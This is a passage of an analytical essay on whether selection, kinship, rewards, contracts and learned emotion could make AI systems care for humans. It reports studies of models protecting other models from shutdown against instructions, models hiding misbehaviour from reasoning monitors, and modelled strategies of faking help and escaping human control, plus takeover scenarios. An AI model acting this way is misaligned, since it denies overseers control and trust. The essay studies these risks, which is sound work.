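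Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could make AI systems selfish and hard to switch off if the systems "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision, varying, and competing for computing power and money. Someone might set up such a contest deliberately, or human error might let systems escape into one. If AI systems instead planned their own redesign, Boudry and Friederich see no reason to call the process blind, and therefore no reason to expect it to produce selfishness by default. But the AI systems would then be the breeders, and they would breed for traits that benefited humans only if they already valued humans.

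### What relatedness could mean for AI systems

Kin selection depends on relatedness as defined earlier, R = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄), which compares how often two particular individuals match (Q) with how often random pairs do (Q̄). Hendrycks's comparison with cows instead treats relatedness as overall similarity.

Exact copies of a model always match, so Q is 1, and R is also 1 as long as the population has any variation. If every AI agent were a copy of the same model, Q̄ would also be 1. R would then be undefined (zero divided by zero), and selection would have no effect because the agents would not differ.

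Developers often adapt one base model into several versions, which are more like siblings than copies. Suppose two such siblings share some trait 95 percent of the time.

| How often random pairs of AI systems match | Relatedness of the siblings |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 0.75 |
| 90 percent | 0.50 |
| 95 percent | 0 |

The siblings are equally alike in all three rows, but their relatedness falls because everyone else has become more like them. This could happen to AI systems if developers trained on the same web pages and imitated each other's products. Boudry and Friederich add that companies borrow ideas from each other so freely that an AI system can inherit traits from several lineages, whereas most animals inherit only from their parents. Two AI systems from rival companies could therefore be closely related with respect to one borrowed trait but unrelated with respect to another.

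Language models also inherit a great deal from humans, because they learn from human writing, so a person and a model might share a disposition to be fair. But for the person to count as kin in Hamilton's sense, helping that person would have to produce more copies of the disposition in future AI systems. That could happen, since a person who gets help might write more, and later models might learn from what they write. But one person's writing makes almost no difference to a model trained on billions of pages. Hendrycks is therefore probably right that kin selection wouldn't protect humans, though resemblance alone doesn't determine who counts as kin.

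Kin selection could even favour harming humans if AI systems and humans counted as one population competing for the same land and electricity. Suppose half of this population is human, two humans or two AI systems share a trait 90 percent of the time, and a human and an AI share it half the time. Random pairs then match 70 percent of the time. Measured against that average, relatedness is about 0.67 between AI systems and −0.67 between an AI and a human. Harming a human could then spread the trait if the harm freed resources for other AI systems. At present, however, when a company replaces one model with another, both competitors are AI systems and a human chooses between them.

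Even a relatedness of 1 isn't enough to make individuals help each other. Waibel's cloned robots came to share food only because the experimenters let robots that collected more reward pass on more genes. Favouritism among AI systems would likewise arise only if some systems favoured their own kind more than others did, and if this favouritism led to more copies of those systems.

Such a process is easy to describe. Suppose that two lineages, A and B, each produce half of the text that developers are considering for training the next generation. AI graders compare two texts at a time, and the winner goes into the training data. Half the graders come from each lineage. The B graders are impartial, but the A graders choose A's text over B's 60 percent of the time. If x is A's share of both texts and graders, its share in the next generation is

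x + 0.2x²(1 − x).

A's share rises from 50 percent to 52.5 percent in one generation and passes 90 percent in the sixteenth. The A graders do not need to know that they are helping relatives, since a preference for A's style would have the same effect. If impartial people did all the grading, A's share would stay at 50 percent, however closely the A models were related.

Relatedness also differs from having the same goal. Two copies of an AI system that both want more paperclips have reason to help each other, even without selection for favouritism. If they worked for rival companies instead, they might compete fiercely, although their relatedness would still be 1.

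### Whether language models prefer AI-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models prefer items that other language models have described. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had models write alternatives, which for the papers were abstracts of roughly the same length as the originals. They then gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both descriptions of an item and had them choose which product, paper or film to recommend. They presented each pair in both orders and did not tell the models who had written which description.

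Models might choose AI-written descriptions because those descriptions are better. To check this, the researchers asked human research assistants to choose as well. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the AI-written version.

| Item | AI author | Chosen by language models | Chosen by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89 | 36 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78 | 61 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70 | 58 |
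| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66 | 29 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60 | 49 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56 | 57 |

The gap is large for products and small or absent for films. Some models also tended to pick whichever description came first. GPT-4 did so 73 percent of the time with films, which may have hidden part of its preference for AI-written text.

The human figures are unreliable, as Laurito and colleagues acknowledge. Only 13 assistants took part, six for each kind of item, and they could say they had no preference, while the models had to choose. The models are also old now. But the difference for products is large enough that a somewhat better sample of humans probably wouldn't remove it.

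A preference for familiar style would explain the results even if the models didn't recognise who wrote the text or favour AI systems as a group. Laurito and colleagues suggest that prose written by a language model may produce a halo effect, making whatever it describes seem better to another model. They also think the AI-written text may have benefited from lacking signs of the writer's race, class or nationality, which can trigger better-known biases. Humans could still lose sales or jobs because of the models' preference, and might have to pay for AI help with their writing to avoid this.

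Hiring offers another way to distinguish a preference for AI in general from a model's preference for its own style. Many job applicants now polish their résumés with the kinds of models that employers use for screening. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Xu, Li and Jiang, examines how this affects screening. TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds* reports that models may favour résumés they generated over those written by humans or competing AI systems. A general preference for AI wouldn't explain why models would favour their own résumés over a competing system's. The pattern fits a preference for their own output, the kind of bias that spread lineage A in the grading example.

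### Whether labels change how models treat others

If every answer comes in the same form and only the group label changes, style can't explain a preference. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions from nine sets of tasks, along with the answers of seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong answer. When the participants had no group label, the models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one 13.3 percent of the time.

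| How the researchers divided participants | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI or human | 17.4 percent | 11.8 percent (no reliable change) |
| Same or different model family | 16.4 percent (no reliable change) | 6.9 percent |
| Blue or green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4 percent | 4.2 percent |

Models gave in slightly more often to other AI systems, but didn't reliably discount humans. Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations for the second result. Training may have taught models to defer to people, or models may treat unlabelled participants as human by default, so the human label would add no information.

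The results for colours count against kinship as an explanation. The blue group was unrelated to a model's ancestry, yet being in it increased conformity as much as being in the same model family did, and models discounted the green group more than they discounted a different family. A lone dissenter who gave the right answer didn't help much. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter from the other one, models gave in 21.4 percent of the time on average across the three divisions.

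Most of these effects disappeared when the researchers asked models to reason before answering. The rate without labels fell to 6.7 percent, and only the colours still made a small but reliable difference. The experiment measured whose answers a model believed, not whom it would help if helping left it worse off.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, came closer to measuring help. They put 64 agents into two meaningless groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients. Each agent chose from 13 divisions, and giving one recipient more always left the other with less. The agents favoured their own group when all the recipients were AI agents. This favouritism vanished when the researchers described the other group as entirely human, and the agents chose divisions near the middle.

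This is the opposite of what we would expect if models saw all AI systems as kin and humans as outsiders. Wang and colleagues think that models learned from human writing to favour their own group, and that a norm about treating humans properly limits this tendency. They warn that the norm can fail when an agent isn't sure it is dealing with a human. The agents also lost nothing by handing out points, so the result doesn't show how much they would give up for a human.

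Earlier work supports the idea that this habit comes from human writing. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) asked 77 models to complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which had been trained on text but not in how to behave, favoured the group called "we" and disparaged outsiders. Only some of the models with further training did so. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) examines a similar bias in agents with assigned personas. It gives an agent a wrong answer from each of two peers, so the agent can't prefer one peer for being right. It also hides the peers' identities to see whether the preference depends on them.

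If models learn favouritism from human text, selection among AI systems need not have produced it. Selection could still preserve it later, for instance if models came to grade each other's training data.

### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports evidence of AI systems favouring each other, with all eight models tested disobeying instructions in order to protect another model from being shut down. They protected even models that had been uncooperative, but protected cooperative ones more, which resembles reciprocity more than kinship.

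Dawn Song, who led the research, said her team didn't know why the models behaved this way (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data, and safety training that taught models to avoid harm too broadly. The last explanation fits Claude Haiku 4.5, which openly refused to help shut down the other model and called doing so harmful. The researchers suggested a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

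An aversion to harming any agent would protect humans too, but solidarity among AI systems might not. The researchers could tell the two apart by putting a human in the other model's place, but Kahn reports that they had not yet tested whether models would go to similar lengths to stop a human employee from being fired.

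## Whether human support can make helping humans pay for AI systems

Boudry and Friederich think that people can breed AI systems to protect humans, the way breeders produced sheepdogs, because people still decide which systems to copy. AI systems also rely on humans for electricity, hardware and repairs, so people could influence selection by giving more of these to the systems that help humans.

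In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler guessed that "the machines will treat us kindly" only because they would depend on humans, as humans depend on the lower animals. The comparison isn't very reassuring, since humans depend on farm animals and treat many of them badly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when Butler would be right. In the model, dependence favours helpful AI systems only if humans give them more support than they give unhelpful ones. The paper is a working draft dated November 2026, and it includes simulations but no data on real systems.

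### Benefits that every lineage shares

The model divides AI systems into instances, each with enough computing power to run one copy of a standard model. The instances in a lineage share a policy, which they pass on to the next generation. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment and lasts between three months and a year. In each generation, an instance can put everything it earns into making more instances, or it can spend a fraction c on a service to humans, such as public health work. Lo and Zhao call an instance aligned if it provides the service and self-directed if it doesn't. These labels describe only behaviour, so an aligned instance doesn't have to care about humans or know that they might help it in return.

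A lineage's services may enrich humans, who can then support more AI systems. This support gives the lineage no advantage over rivals that receive it equally. Suppose that lineage A helps humans, which reduces its growth factor by 10 percent, and lineage B never does. A's help makes humans rich enough to double every lineage's growth factor, so B multiplies by 2 in each generation and A by 1.8. After 20 generations, the ratio of A's size to B's has fallen to about 12 percent of its starting value, although both lineages have grown faster than they would have without A's help.

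Humans can prevent this by rewarding and repairing the instances that help. Let s be the chance that they support an aligned instance, and 1 − s the chance that they support a self-directed one. Lo and Zhao call s the targeting accuracy. The difference between the two chances is

r = s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1.

If people give support at random, s is 0.5 and r is zero, so selection favours giving no help, however much the AI systems need humans. If s is 0.9, r is 0.8.

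### Paying for help

Suppose that humans reward instances in ordinary times, and let B be the reward as a fraction of what a self-directed instance normally earns. On average an aligned instance gets rB more in rewards than a self-directed one, and it spends c on helping. Helping therefore pays for itself when

rB ≥ c.

Selection then favours lineages in which every instance helps. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with targeting in place of relatedness.

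If helping costs a tenth of an instance's normal earnings and s is 0.9, the reward must be at least 12.5 percent of those earnings. An aligned instance then gets 11.25 percent on average for a service that costs it 10 percent, so humans are more or less buying the service. The minimum reward rises steeply as targeting becomes less accurate. If s is 0.6, r is only 0.2 and the reward must be at least 50 percent.

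### Helping as insurance

Some helping can persist even if humans don't reward it in ordinary times, because all the instances in a lineage can fail at once, and humans may then choose which ones to restore. The instances share weights, data and infrastructure, so one fault or power shortage could disable thousands of them. Lo and Zhao give the example of OpenAI, which reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem.

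Let p be the chance of a shared failure in any generation. Suppose for the moment that targeting is perfect and that the AI systems cannot repair themselves. A lineage in which a fraction f of the instances help then keeps only that fraction after a failure, if restoration replaces each of them one for one. In an ordinary generation, helping reduces its growth by a factor of 1 − cf. Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. It maximises

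p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − cf),

which gives f = p/c, up to a maximum of 1. A lineage that never helped would grow faster than the others until the first failure and then die out.

Imperfect targeting reduces this share, because humans restore some instances that never helped. So does self-repair, which protects an instance whether it helped or not. Let u be the AI's capacity for self-repair as a fraction of humans' capacity to restore it. The share that selection favours is then

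f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)u/r,

or zero if the result is negative.

With a failure rate of 2 percent, a cost of 10 percent, a targeting accuracy of 0.9 and no self-repair, the formula gives 0.2 − 0.1225 = 0.0775. This means that 7.75 percent of the favoured lineage's instances help humans. The table compares this lineage with two others over 50 generations that include one failure.

| Instances that help | Instances left after the failure | Growth in an ordinary generation, relative to never helping | Final size, relative to never helping |
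|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 percent | 1 | 1 |
| 7.75 percent | 16 percent | 0.992 | 1.11 |
| All | 90 percent | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Helping a little protects an AI system and takes few resources, but helping all the time takes far more than the protection is worth. Even the best mixture of helping and not helping gives an advantage of only 11 percent after 50 generations, which could take anywhere from 12 to 50 years.

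The result is also fragile. Helping disappears if the AI's capacity for self-repair exceeds about 6 percent of humans' capacity to restore it. Even if the AI has no capacity for self-repair, helping disappears if targeting accuracy, s, falls below about 0.855. Targeting accuracy depends on both judging instances correctly and acting on those judgements. If evaluators are right nine times in ten and institutions follow their verdicts nine times in ten, s is only 0.82.

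More reliable engineering also weakens the incentive to help humans. If the failure rate fell from 2 percent to 1 percent, the favoured share would be zero, because insuring against such a rare event would not be worthwhile.

Ordinary rewards are much more powerful than the prospect of restoration. The next table uses the same failure rate, cost and targeting accuracy.

| Reward, as a share of normal earnings | Share of instances that help |
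|---|---|
| None | 7.75 percent |
| 5 percent | 21 percent |
| 10 percent | 89 percent |
| 12.5 percent or more | 100 percent |

Humans who wanted to use this mechanism would do better to pay AI systems regularly for help than to rely on the systems needing rescue.

The insurance argument assumes that the instances in a lineage choose independently, so that some help while others don't. If they all had to act alike, only the top and bottom rows of the first table would be possible, and selection would favour never helping. The model also leaves out any AI system that understands the selection pressure and plans around it. Nobody has measured the failure rate, and Lo and Zhao know of no record of events that could be used to estimate it. They disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude to derive several of the mathematical results, though the main formula is easy to check by hand.

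### Growing autonomy

AI lineages might come to protect themselves, spending earnings on their own backups and repair systems instead of on helping humans. In the example, if humans restore each instance they choose one for one, every 1 percent of earnings spent on helping saves an additional 8 percent of the lineage in a failure. If 1 percent spent on backups saves more than that, selection favours backups, and helping stops entirely instead of declining gradually. The lineage still spends slightly under 1 percent of its earnings on insurance, but none of it goes to humans.

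Autonomy can also grow without better technology. If humans can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance can expect less human help as the AI population grows. An AI whose capacity for self-repair started at 1 percent of what humans offered would pass the 6 percent threshold once the population had grown just over sixfold. A large failure could bring the population back below the threshold and make helping worthwhile again. Lo and Zhao show that helping disappears permanently if the AI population can keep growing without human restoration.

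### Free-riding among humans

Finding out which AI systems are helpful takes effort. If helpful systems benefit everyone equally, people who don't check get the same benefit without that effort. Targeting support at helpful systems is then a public good, and in the model the people who do it gradually die out, followed by the helpful systems.

Targeting support at AI systems that help humans can persist if the people who do it get some of the benefit themselves, but only if enough people already do it. In the example, if careful people target their support with an accuracy of 0.9 and everyone else gives support at random, careful people must make up at least 89 percent of the population before selection favours any helping. Below that level, they put effort into checking and get no benefit from it.

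This is the least realistic part of the model, because it treats carefulness as an inherited trait that spreads over human generations. In practice, companies and governments do most of the evaluating, and a government can tax everyone to pay for it. The public-good problem would still arise between companies or countries, since each would prefer that another pay for the testing.

### Imperfect evaluation

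Humans can also restrict the systems they consider self-directed, for example by denying them computing power. The danger is that appearing helpful may reduce a lineage's growth less than being helpful does. In an example from Lo and Zhao, evaluators misjudge one instance in ten. Helping reduces an instance's growth by 10 percent, faking help by 15 percent, and escaping human control by 20 percent. Faking and escaping always work. The table shows growth relative to a self-directed instance that nobody penalises.

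| Penalty for seeming self-directed | Self-directed | Helping | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30 percent | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90 percent | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Helping does best only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. A weaker penalty doesn't outweigh what instances lose by helping. A stronger one hurts the helpful instances that evaluators misjudge, while the fakers avoid it. If faking also carried a 20 percent loss, however, no penalty would be too strong, so making deception harder would be more useful than increasing the penalty.

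There is some evidence that penalties can lead AI systems to hide misbehaviour rather than stop it. Lo and Zhao cite work in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that was visible in their reasoning, and under strong pressure the models learned to hide it. This happened during training rather than through competition between lineages.

Even penalties that work have no lasting effect once humans stop applying them. Suppose people then support AI systems at random and failures are rare. If always helping reduces a lineage's growth by 5 percent per generation, then after 50 generations the ratio of its size to that of a self-directed lineage falls to about 8 percent of its starting value.

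### When some help is too little

Humans could die out in the model even if selection continued to favour some helping. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned instances increase human population growth, that self-directed instances reduce it, and that both effects get stronger as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If these effects can grow without limit, humans need the total good done by aligned instances to exceed the total harm done by self-directed ones. If an aligned instance does as much good as a self-directed instance does harm, at least half the instances must be aligned. A share of 7.75 percent would be enough only if each aligned instance did about 12 times as much good as a self-directed instance did harm.

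If AI systems depend completely on humans to restore them after failures, humans have some protection even when too few instances help them. As humans decline, they restore fewer failed systems, so the AI population shrinks and humans can recover. In one simulation, the AI population collapses this way and later grows again. This protection disappears if AI systems can repair themselves well enough for their population to keep growing without human help.

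The outcome can then depend on luck. In two simulations with identical starting conditions, humans flourished when the first human generation saw five shared failures and headed for extinction when it saw only one. The additional failures slowed the AI population's growth, which gave humans time to become numerous enough for their support to matter. In 52 percent of 1,000 simulations, enough AI instances began helping humans within ten human generations.

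Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of values, assuming no rewards and no self-repair. Selection favoured enough helping in 2.4 percent of them, and in 36 percent with a reward of 20 percent of normal earnings. The ranges of values are illustrative, so these percentages are not probabilities that humans will survive, but they suggest that restoration alone is a weak basis for coexistence and that rewards are a better one.

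### Proposals for symbiosis

The idea that AI might outgrow a partnership with humans dates back to at least 1991, when, according to Lo and Zhao, Farmer and Belin described early artificial life-forms that needed humans to reproduce. In their account, this symbiosis could give way to autonomous systems able to modify themselves.

In *Incentivized Symbiosis*, Chaffer, Goldston and Gemach D.A.T.A. I (2024) propose a social contract between humans and AI, with its rules and rewards written into a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. Programs called smart contracts would carry out the terms automatically. The third author is an AI agent, which the paper presents as an example of the cooperation it recommends.

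The proposal is conceptual and includes no model or experiment. A blockchain could make it harder for either side to withhold an agreed payment or alter the record afterwards. It wouldn't ensure that payments go to AIs that help people, because someone would still have to tell the payment program whether an AI had helped.

### Turning conflict into trade

Ordinary law rewards useful services by letting the provider make a contract and keep the payment. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to them. Corporations already have these rights. The argument concerns AI systems of roughly human ability that have their own goals and can plan, and it doesn't depend on whether they are conscious.

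Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company has good reason to replace a system that shares 40 percent of its goals with one that shares 80 percent, and the first system has reason to resist. The police, and perhaps the army, would take the company's side, so the AI would have reason to disable humans in general. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. The middle column of the table gives their payoffs. The last column adds an invented gain from trade of 3,000 for each side, available only if neither attacks.

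| | No AI rights | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side attacks | 3,000 each | 6,000 each |
| One side attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Both sides attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |

Without trade, attacking is better whatever the other side does. With trade, a side that expects peace does better by keeping it, because it gets 6,000 by keeping the peace and 5,000 by attacking. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, since a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. With these numbers, each side should keep the peace if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so. The law might help by giving both sides a common expectation.

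Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AI systems with punishment would not have the same effect, because if a system already expects humans to delete it, punishment can't leave it worse off. A fine can deter a system once it owns property.

They also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough on its own to prevent conflict. In one version of their model, an AI with this right gets 1,500 for obeying humans who exploit it, which is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. Humans get 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it fighting. That would leave them with less than 3,000, so no such bargain would work. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since everything it gives the AI comes out of their own share,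 whereas trade benefits both sides and so gives both a reason to continue.

Contracts would also reduce free-riding. Someone who buys a medical diagnosis from an AI has a personal stake in its accuracy and won't willingly pay a system that provides nothing. But the buyer has much less reason to care about harm to other people. A contract therefore rewards an AI for being useful to its customers, which can differ from being good for humanity.

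### When rights stop binding

A contract protects people only while somebody can enforce it. Salib and Goldstein accept that humans and AI systems couldn't credibly sign a contract not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. They rely instead on many small bargains that courts can enforce and that together make peace worth keeping. They also accept that a powerful enough AI might need nothing from humans and face no danger in attacking them, though they expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable for longer than many people think.

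The expected length of the trade matters as much as its yearly value. The invented gain of 3,000 could come from trade worth 300 a year that continues indefinitely, if the AI gives each year 90 percent of the weight of the year before. If the AI expects to need nothing from humans after five years, the trade is worth only about 1,230 to it. Peace is then worth about 4,230, less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. The AI would have to expect the trade to last at least 11 years for peace to be the better choice.

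Property rights also don't give an AI a reason to obey laws it can break unnoticed. Some supporters of AI rights reply that AI systems might want a general rule against robbing the weak, because today's most capable systems will probably be weaker than later ones. Young people have a similar reason to want the old protected, since they expect to grow old themselves. That reasoning could restrain an AI that expected to be overtaken and still wanted to keep its property. But a rule that covered older AI systems and not humans would protect its property just as well.

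Owning property could also make AI systems less dependent on people, since they could buy their own backups and data centres. In the worked example, helping that depended on humans restoring the AI would soon end. Helping that depends on payment is more robust. In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage keeps helping however well it can repair itself, as long as the reward covers the cost of helping. But the reward has to keep up with what the AI could earn by working for itself. If an instance's ordinary earnings doubled while a reward worth 12.5 percent of them stayed the same in absolute terms, the reward would be worth only 6.25 percent. The share of instances helping humans would then fall from 100 percent to 28 percent, even without any self-repair.

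## Whether cooperation for gain turns into concern for others

Rewards, contracts and threats give an AI system a reason to help people only while it needs or fears them. Concern for people would last longer. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, an agent has concern for its partner if w, the weight it gives the partner's points relative to its own, is above zero. People often become fond of colleagues and customers whom they first dealt with only for gain, so w can rise in humans. Whether it would rise in an AI depends on what makes it rise in humans.

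### Emotions that make promises believable

Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells a story by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a kidnapper regrets his crime and wants to free his victim. The victim would promise not to go to the police, but once free he would have no reason to keep quiet, and both men know it. If the kidnapper could see that guilt would stop the victim from breaking his word, he could safely let him go.

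The economist Robert Frank argued that emotions solve problems of this kind. A blush may embarrass a liar by exposing the lie, but Frank (1987) points out in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that being known to blush is a great advantage when others have to trust you. His later book adds other emotions. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason* that guilt can stop people from cheating when they would gain from it, and anger can make them punish a cheat when punishment isn't worth the trouble.

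Suppose you can either keep some goods or hand them to a partner who can sell them. If you keep them, you each get 1 point. If you hand them over, your partner can share the proceeds, which gives you 3 points each, or keep everything, which gives your partner 5 and you nothing. A partner with concern w for you shares only if w exceeds 2/3, the same threshold as for a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma. If you can see your partner's w, you will hand over the goods only when it is above that threshold. A partner who visibly has that much concern for you therefore gets 3 points instead of 1.

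This works only if cheats can't fake the signal. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (Koliofotis, 2021) suggests why emotions might be hard to fake. If a single emotion causes both the visible sign and the cooperative behaviour, nobody can suppress the behaviour without changing the sign. An AI's expressions of sympathy are mostly words, and developers can train its words separately from its conduct. A pattern inside the model that reliably drove its helpful conduct would be harder to fake. But if developers rewarded models for showing that pattern, training might produce the pattern without the conduct.

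*Emotions as strategic signals* objects that Frank's theory depends on a version of Gauthier's constrained maximisation, which critics have badly damaged. The objection matters less if the aim is only to explain behaviour. Frank's theory then needs guilt to make people keep costly bargains, but it doesn't need to show, as Gauthier had to, that keeping them is rational.

A larger limitation is that many of these emotions aren't concern for others. The victim who feels guilty about breaking his promise may not care what happens to the kidnapper. Anger also makes threats believable, just as guilt makes promises believable. An AI with the full human set of commitment emotions would therefore be more trustworthy than one without them, but also more vengeful.

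### When selection favours concern

Economists have studied which preferences spread if people act rationally on whatever they want, but their material success determines how many others inherit or copy their preferences. Alger and colleagues list three conditions that together let selfish preferences resist every rival:

- The population is very large and uniform, and each newcomer copies its preferences from one parent.
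- Partners don't know each other's preferences, but have accurate beliefs about how common each kind is.
- Every pair is equally likely to meet.

These conditions are sufficient and, outside a few borderline cases, also necessary. Unselfish preferences therefore usually need at least one of them to fail.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, drop the third condition and keep preferences private. They measure how much like meets like with an index of assortativity, σ. This is the chance that a member of the established type meets its own type, minus the chance that a rare newcomer meets the established type. It is 0 when people meet at random and 1/2 when siblings deal with each other. Let π(x, y) be your payoff from doing x when your partner does y. The preferences that selection favours are then

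u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x), with κ = σ.

The first term is your actual payoff. The second is what you would get if your partner did the same as you, which is close to Kant's test of what would happen if everyone acted that way. Someone with κ = 0 is purely selfish, and someone with κ = 1 considers only the Kantian test. When κ equals σ, people already behave in the way that would be best for a rare newcomer, so no newcomer can do better.

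In the one-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two such players always defect if κ is at most 1/4 and always cooperate if it is at least 2/3. Siblings, with κ at 1/2, would each cooperate with probability 2/3.

Such players can cooperate without caring about each other. In Skyrms's stag hunt, a cooperator paired with a defector gets 1 point, while the defector gets 2 points whatever the other player does. A player with κ at 1 still cooperates with a defector, even though this loses it a point and helps no one, whereas a benevolent player would stop cooperating.

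Selection can also favour unselfish preferences when partners can see them, as in the example of the goods. But visible concern can put a player at a disadvantage. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player whose w is above 2/3 cooperates even with a known defector, and gets 0 while the defector gets 5. Concern does better if it is conditional. Players who care only about partners who also care get 3 points from each other and 1 from selfish players, while selfish players get 1 from everyone. Conditional concern can therefore spread, but it doesn't benefit those who can't show that they return it.

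Preferences that are useful to display aren't always kind, either. Alger and Weibull give the example of competing firms that choose how much to produce. A firm earns more profit if its rivals know that it rewards its manager for sales as well as profit, because the rivals expect it to produce a lot and so produce less themselves.

For AI, the first condition for selfishness partly holds, since developers copy systems exactly. The second partly fails, because developers can inspect and test an AI's preferences, though not reliably. But inspection and testing favour concern for humans only while humans can refuse to deal with systems that lack it. The third fails when copies of one model mostly work together. That raises σ among AI systems, but it doesn't make an AI's human partners more likely to carry preferences that are copied along with its own.

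Alger and Weibull also assume that partners have the same role, or are equally likely to end up in either role. An AI much more powerful than humans would be unlikely to end up in a human's position. Their result therefore gives more reason to expect AI copies to treat each other well than to treat humans well.

### Kindness as an evolutionary shortcut

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human kindness depended on accidents that AI development won't repeat. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the online supplement to their book, they suggest that early humans needed to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but our ancestors could use their own similar brains as templates. Imagining another person's state of mind was never fully separate from having one's own feelings, so we wince when somebody else drops a rock on their toe.

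Yudkowsky and Soares think that limited intelligence also made human kindness broader. Our ancestors formed friendships and alliances before they could work out explicitly who was related to them and who would repay a favour. Natural selection instead gave them feelings that roughly tracked both, and these grew into a general goodwill that can extend to anyone. They imagine aliens who were better at mathematics before they began living in large groups. Such aliens might instinctively know that one individual shares 50 percent of their ancestry and another 12.5 percent, and might form alliances only on that basis or by explicit agreement. They could cooperate very well without feeling any warmth towards outsiders.

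An AI doesn't begin with a humanlike brain that it can use to imagine humans. It has to learn to predict people, who are unlike it, without having toes or pain nerves. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the AI to a robot arm, which works without blood although a human arm can't.

They add that accidents of culture also contributed to human concern for outsiders. They think the Christian belief that God made all human beings was important in largely ending slavery, and that this belief may have spread partly because it motivated Christians to send missionaries abroad. They wouldn't be shocked if only 1 percent of alien species cared about outsiders, and they consider such concern even less likely in AI.

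The argument refutes the claim that any intelligent cooperator must come to care about others, but it is weaker as a forecast about particular AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares call their account of empathy oversimplified, and nobody can check it against other intelligent species. Language models also learn to predict humans from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about feelings. They might represent sympathy in detail without being moved by it, as a novelist can write a convincing murderer. But training also makes models act in humanlike ways, and some of what they use to imitate a kind person may guide their own conduct, though the comparison with a robot arm doesn't show how much.

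### The dispute over slight kindness

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagrees with Soares and argues that AI systems could well have a little kindness. He defines kindness as the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping existing weak agents get what they want. He thinks humans as a whole would devote much more than a millionth of their resources to this. He objects to how confidently Yudkowsky and Soares seem to expect an AI's share to be below a trillionth, or exactly zero.

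Even a very small share of an AI's resources could matter to humans. Earth receives slightly less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that controlled the Sun's whole output and spent a billionth of it on humans could let Earth keep all the sunlight it gets now. Christiano thinks that nobody would have to die at that level of kindness. He allows that at a trillionth, the AI might only store records of people's brains. Slight kindness would not make an AI takeover safe, and he puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent.

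He first points out that humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, have some concern for weaker creatures. Selection hardly works against such slight concern because it is so small a disadvantage. Human preferences are also varied and inconsistent, and if an AI's are too, there are many chances for at least one of them to involve kindness.

He draws the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky's list of the accidents behind human kindness. If ten separate features of human history each made people somewhat kinder, other minds probably have a different set of features that do the same. For AI systems, the obvious candidates include being trained to imitate humans, who are often kind, and being trained in settings where kindness to humans is a good way to succeed. So training might turn cooperation for reward into concern, much as evolution gave parents love for their children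 instead of a wish to maximise their descendants. But a desire for approval would earn the same rewards as concern, and no general argument shows which one training would produce.

Christiano finds one opposing argument more compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while humans were fairly unintelligent, whereas developers continue to train AI systems as they become more capable. Further training might remove kindness that began as a rough shortcut. He replies that this would happen only if kindness were a disadvantage in training, though he accepts that long training on tasks that penalised kindness would eventually eliminate it.

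Soares questions what the kindness would consist of. An agent could satisfy people's preferences by granting wishes that ruin them, and he asks whether an AI serving a baby's preferences would let it grow up. He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thinks that people who met a young alien civilisation would teach it friendship rather than just give it what it wanted. An AI with similar tendencies might use the tiny share of its resources set aside for humans to turn them into something it preferred.

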